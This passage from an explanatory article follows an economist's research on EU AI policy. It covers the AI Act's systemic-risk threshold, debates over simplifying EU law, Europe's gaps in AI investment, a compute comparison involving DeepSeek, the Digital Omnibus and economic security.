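| Incidents | Compulsory reporting for systemic models | Compulsory reporting of serious incidents for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
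| Safety and security | Heavy investment | Reduction of systemic risks and adequate cybersecurity, with no spending requirement (Article 55) |

Article 54 adds a duty that Marcus had not discussed: providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The Act also sets a numerical threshold, which Marcus had not done. A model poses a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens raises the total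 to about 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. It can change the threshold too, and may have to, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

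Marcus argued for selecting models by the size of the firm and the number of people its mistakes could reach, while the Act starts from what the model can do. A small company with a very capable model and few customers would therefore bear the full burden under the Act, but might escape it under his approach.

The larger difference is in the rules for providers below the systemic level. Marcus wanted every provider to look for risks and test its model. The adopted general-purpose rules require these providers to describe the testing they have done, but not to look for risks or reduce them.

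The similarities between the two schemes do not show that Marcus influenced the law, because ideas may have passed to him from people close to the negotiations as easily as the other way. He took the three basic duties from Parliament's draft. For the criteria, he cited work by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University and by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, whom he also thanked for extensive comments on the paper.

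### Too lenient or too early

On 23 October 2023, the day before a round of negotiations on the Act, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) criticised leaked proposals for sorting generative AI systems into groups with different duties. In BEUC's *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023), its deputy head, Ursula Pachl, argued that consumers need the same protection whether they deal with a large company or a small one. BEUC feared that many systems would face only weak transparency requirements, and it called the sorting method unclear and complex. It did not mention Marcus's paper, but its objection applies to any scheme with lighter rules for some providers.

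Marcus answered that a small provider's mistakes do less damage. They do less in total, but a person who acts on a chatbot's false medical advice is no better off because the chatbot has few users. His stronger answer is the set of minimum duties he proposed for all providers, which the adopted Act weakened. The Act does put duties on high-risk products whatever the size of the model inside them, so a hiring tool built on a small model is still covered. The gap is in ordinary chatbots and image generators, where BEUC expected manipulation, fraud and convincing errors.

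Bertin Martens, a Bruegel colleague who had also commented on Marcus's paper, asked whether the EU was regulating too early but did not settle the question. According to *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Bruegel's summary of his analysis, users can get around the guardrails in general-purpose models in many ways, and start-ups and large technology firms were competing vigorously. He expected the outcome to depend on whether the detailed rules and guidelines from the Commission and its new AI Office encouraged trustworthy AI or stifled innovation.

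Marcus had offered a partial reply in July 2023, arguing that lighter duties would spare small European developers and that an adjustable list of models would let regulation develop with the market. Adjusting the list helps if the Commission has chosen the wrong models, but not if nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work. Marcus had also complained that Parliament's draft relied heavily on future standards and guidelines.

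He gave that uncertainty more weight when he wrote about faked election material. On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to act against AI-generated images, audio and video that deceive voters. Critics complained that the promises were vague and unenforceable. In Bruegel's *Tech firms’ promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), Marcus accepted these criticisms but called them "beside the point". He opposed compulsory global rules for the time being, because nobody had a complete solution and there was no time to put one in place before that year's elections. He argued that companies with staff and tools already working on false content could do more at once, and that the others could at least share good practice and be open about what they were doing.

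## Studies of European competitiveness in AI at Bruegel and CEPS

Three months after his comment on election fakes, Marcus turned from how the EU should regulate AI to why Europe had so few large technology companies. He and Maria Alessandra Rossi examined the usual explanations in *Strengthening EU digital competitiveness* (Marcus and Rossi, 2024), a report for the Centre for a Digital Society. These were weak capital markets, scarce skills, insolvency rules that differ between countries, regulatory burdens, gaps in the single market and inadequate infrastructure. They also asked why earlier remedies had failed. They timed the report for the incoming Parliament and Commission. Enrico Letta had just delivered an official report on the single market, and Mario Draghi, like Letta a former Italian prime minister, was preparing one on competitiveness.

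Marcus and Rossi cited a European Investment Bank survey in which 65.4 percent of small and medium-sized firms and 60.2 percent of large ones considered regulation and taxes a serious obstacle to investment. The question also covered taxes, licences and permits, many of which are national, so the figures do not measure concern about EU law alone.

Marcus also compiled a dataset of the EU's digital laws with Kamil Sekut of Bruegel and Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had commented on his AI Act paper. They published it in 2023, and Bruegel lists a later version from June 2024. The EU had 7 such laws in 2000, 20 in 2011 and 88 in 2024. The number grew faster after 2015, when the Commission launched its digital single market strategy. Marcus, who had estimated the gains from that strategy with colleagues in 2019, was now counting its laws as a possible burden. In July 2024 he published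 an opinion piece of his own, *Europe can produce its own tech giants — here's how*.

### Counting laws

Marcus and Sekut measured EU law as a whole that September in Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law* (2024). They counted the Commission's legislative proposals and the average length of the articles and annexes, leaving out preambles. Marcus published the underlying counts a month later in *How to achieve better EU laws* (2024). The counts cover the first four years of each five-year term. The last column of the table shows the number of proposals multiplied by their average length.

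| Commission | Proposals | Average length in words | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodi, 1999–2004 | 374 | 4,501 | 1.7 million |
| Barroso I, 2004–2009 | 434 | – | – |
| Barroso II, 2009–2014 | 496 | about 7,900 | 3.9 million |
| Juncker, 2014–2019 | 378 | about 7,800 | 3.0 million |
| Von der Leyen I, 2019–2024 | 431 | 8,582 | 3.7 million |

The average proposal nearly doubled in length over the period, but most of that growth came before 2014. By this rough calculation, total volume peaked under Barroso's second Commission. Juncker deliberately proposed fewer laws, and the number fell by 24 percent. It rose again under von der Leyen, but Marcus and Sekut thought the pandemic, more than restraint, kept it below the Barroso peak.

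Marcus and Sekut found that von der Leyen's first Commission did little to tidy up old law. It prepared 8 codifications, which merge a law and its amendments into one text, and 17 recasts, which also change the substance. They suspected that politicians avoid this work because it is hard and wins few votes.

The two measures are crude, as Marcus and Sekut acknowledged. They cover the Commission's proposals, which can differ greatly from the laws the EU enacts, and a law may be long because it spells out exemptions. The Martens Centre (2026), the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, nevertheless used the word counts in a brief on simplification. IDDRI (2025), a French institute for sustainable development, cited both the September analysis and the report with Rossi.

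### How the EU makes its laws

By October 2024 Marcus was an Associate Senior Research Fellow at CEPS, in its unit for global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. CEPS published his paper on better laws, which contains 12 recommendations for the incoming European Commission.

Marcus called himself a great fan of the EU's procedure as designed, in which the Commission should assess a law's likely effects before proposing it and evaluate the results some years later. In practice, the Commission submitted 55 percent of its proposals in 2010–2013 and 54 percent in 2015–2018 without an impact assessment. It gave no adequate reason for 42.1 percent of the omissions in 2015.

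Parliament and the member states then amend the proposal, and nobody recalculates the cost. Marcus wanted an addendum to the impact assessment before the final vote. Parliament's research service had reviewed the assessments for the AI Act and three other major digital laws, but he compared each eight-page review to "a book report written by a talented college student". The later evaluations were weaker still because the Commission conducted them itself. He suggested that the EU's Court of Auditors do them instead, with more staff.

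He also criticised the Commission's "one in one out" policy, which is supposed to offset the burden of new laws by reducing the burden of existing ones. It counts only administrative costs, such as filling in reports, and ignores the often much larger cost of changing how a business operates. It also uses the cost of the law as proposed.

One of Marcus's examples is that the EU passed dozens of laws for the digital single market between 2014 and 2019, yet complaints from online merchants seemed slightly more common than before. His own earlier work, in 2019, had used the Commission's forecasts to estimate that such laws would bring gains of €177 billion a year. The merchants' experience is a reason to doubt that the full gain arrived.

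### Where the money for generative AI goes

Marcus and his CEPS colleagues applied these concerns to AI in a study for the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU* (Balland et al., 2025) examines systems that create text, images or other content and the models they are built on. Marcus wrote it with Pierre-Alexandre Balland, Olesya Grabova, Robert Praas and Andrea Renda, CEPS's director of research. The final report is dated 30 January 2025, and CEPS released it on 10 March.

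For investment they used Crunchbase, a database of company funding, and for patents they used Google Patents. They also interviewed four people, from a French trade union, two civil society groups and Google, and held a roundtable in November 2024. They then sorted companies by their place in the value chain, the series of steps from computer chips to finished products:

| Stage | What the companies do | European examples |
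|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Supply chips, data and cloud computing | ASML (machines for making chips), OVHcloud |
| Modelling | Train foundation models | Mistral |
| Model hosting | Connect models to customers' systems | Poolside |
| Deployment | Build applications for end users | Meero, Helsing |

At every stage, American companies received over 80 percent of the funding in Balland and colleagues' comparison of the United States, the EU and China. They call this a share of global funding, but the comparison leaves out countries such as the United Kingdom and Israel, so the true American share must be somewhat lower, though the gap would still be very large.

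US investors also fund European firms. In 2023 they supplied $230 million of the $559 million invested in generative AI companies in the EU, or 41 percent. Magic, a coding start-up that began in Austria, moved to San Francisco.

Balland and colleagues also compared the EU's public €2.1 billion AI Factories programme, which gives companies and researchers access to supercomputers, with the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States. Stargate is a plan by private companies to invest up to that amount in AI infrastructure by 2029. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much the two governments spend, but it illustrates the shortage of private capital in Europe. The researchers concluded that the EU should rely more on freeing up private funding than on spending public money.

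### Energy, cars and schools

Balland and colleagues chose three sectors for case studies because they saw European strengths or an important public goal in each, even though finance and healthcare had attracted more investment in generative AI.

In renewable energy, the Danish grid operator Energinet forecasts supply and demand with AI. Schneider Electric, a French company, analyses sensor data to find equipment that is about to fail. Umicore, a Belgian materials company, is developing battery materials with a Microsoft service built on OpenAI's models. Balland and colleagues saw batteries as the EU's best opportunity in the sector and pointed to Poland, which they ranked as the second-largest producer of lithium-ion batteries after China. They also described the bankruptcy of Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that had raised more than $10 billion, as a warning against overambition.

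German carmakers and research institutes are generating artificial driving data in the nxtAIM project because self-driving systems need training on dangerous situations, which are rare and costly to record on real roads. BMW plans its factories in a virtual environment made by Nvidia, and Volkswagen has added ChatGPT to its voice assistant. Balland and colleagues worried that the AI Act's broad definition of a "safety component" could subject too many systems in self-driving cars to its stricter rules.

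In education, they described a Dutch project that collects examples of AI use from 14 secondary schools to write a practical guide for teachers and pupils. They also cited a survey at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, where 52 percent of the teachers who responded used generative AI. Preparing classes was the most common purpose, at 27 percent.

The cases show that European organisations are trying the technology, but they include few measurements of its benefits. Many rest on announcements by the companies or projects involved. Forecasting demand and detecting faults are established uses of machine learning that do not require generative AI. Umicore, BMW and Volkswagen all rely on American suppliers, so adopting AI quickly could make Europe more dependent on them.

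### Did DeepSeek need 50 times less computing power?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its r1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the date on the CEPS study. Balland and colleagues still worked it into their argument, suggesting that developers could perhaps train models with one-fiftieth of the computing power that current methods required, which would help Europe overcome its shortage of large data centres.

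The figure seems to come from estimates that training DeepSeek cost 2 percent, or one fiftieth, as much as training OpenAI's best models. But cost is not the same as computing power. A company can cut its costs by using cheaper chips, and an estimate looks lower if it covers only the final training run and omits earlier experiments.

The rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token gives a rough check. DeepSeek built r1 on V3, a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 12 times as many. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to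 make the same comparison with its models.

A twelvefold saving is still large, so Balland and colleagues had good reason to want European developers to study DeepSeek's methods. They also saw DeepSeek's decision to publish the model as an opportunity for Europe, which has an active community of open-source programmers. But they expected investment needs to remain substantial, and the Commission has since sought more computing power. In February 2025 it announced plans for a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", much larger data centres for training advanced models.

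Other researchers at CEPS questioned whether these sites would produce the promised results. Their paper's title asks whether the factories will be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert". The paper, summarised in CEPS's *Annual Report 2025*, examines where the Commission is putting the factories, what kind of computers they will contain and what AI they are likely to support.

### The recommendations

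The most ambitious proposal from Balland and colleagues was a "CERN for AI", named after the laboratory near Geneva where European countries pool their research in particle physics. A central hub with regional branches would share computers and attract researchers. Separately, the EU would build a network of computing centres open to universities and small businesses, after mapping what it already had. The researchers did not estimate the cost of either project.

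They wanted the United Kingdom, which had rejoined the EU's Horizon research programme, to be treated as far as possible as "part of the EU family" in AI research. To raise capital, they suggested making it easier for pension funds and insurers to invest, and using unspent money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

On regulation, they recommended a single system for reporting cybersecurity incidents and clearer definitions of high-risk AI and open-source software. They thought the EU should consider delaying parts of the AI Act until technical standards were ready. They also called for AI safety institutes to develop and enforce standards and tests, and for workers to have a say in the design of AI systems from the start. These aims are compatible as long as simplification removes duplicate paperwork and not the checks themselves.

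### The Digital Omnibus and the argument over simplification

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law, in November 2025. Its AI part became law in June 2026 and postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August. The Commission had proposed final deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It had also proposed extending some of the relief for small firms to slightly larger ones. The rules for general-purpose models already applied and were not postponed.

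A sound practical argument for the delay, made earlier by Balland and colleagues, is that companies need standards to know what compliance involves. More broadly, the Commission wants to cut companies' administrative costs by €37.5 billion from an estimated €150 billion a year, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation. Marcus had shown that exemptions for small firms are not enough, because small firms often supply larger ones, which pass their own obligations down to them.

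If the AI Act is delayed, companies will face much the same requirements later, and in the meantime people whom a hiring system wrongly rejects will have less protection. Compliance with the Act also cannot explain the investment gap that Balland and colleagues measured, because their data end in 2024, before its obligations began to apply. Investors may have anticipated the costs, but Europe's weak capital markets and fragmented single market predate the Act.

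The Commission's haste has also drawn criticism. CEPS's *The European Commission is neglecting evidence-based law-making* (2026) accepts the need for simplification but describes an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared earlier proposals on corporate sustainability rules, migration and farming. It had failed to consult properly and had given poor evidence that the proposals were urgent. Other Commission departments had 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the sustainability package.

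Her findings bear on the conditions Marcus set for simplification, although they do not concern the Digital Omnibus. He had written in October 2024 that simplifying laws need not reduce protection, because experience shows which parts of a law fail to achieve their purpose. Identifying those parts requires the evaluations he found missing.

### Economic security

In November 2025, the European Parliament's industry committee heard Marcus and Ceren Ergenc present a CEPS study on what Europe can learn from China's use of economic coercion, *The next steps for European economic security*. Economic coercion means using trade or investment, or threats to restrict them, to change another government's policy.

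When the January study discussed the leverage that technology gives a supplier, it focused mainly on the United States. Balland and colleagues warned that the new American administration might exploit Europe's dependence more readily than any in the previous 80 years. They also noted that China controlled 85 percent of the world's battery-cell production.

On 3 December 2025 the Commission adopted a new approach to economic security, which aims to anticipate risks instead of reacting to each crisis (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the strategy treats a supply-chain dependency of roughly 60 percent as high-risk. CSIS objects that the EU cannot tell where the danger is greatest without knowing its suppliers' own suppliers, several steps back. The value chain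 in the January study is a start on mapping these suppliers for AI, but it records who receives investment, not who buys from whom.
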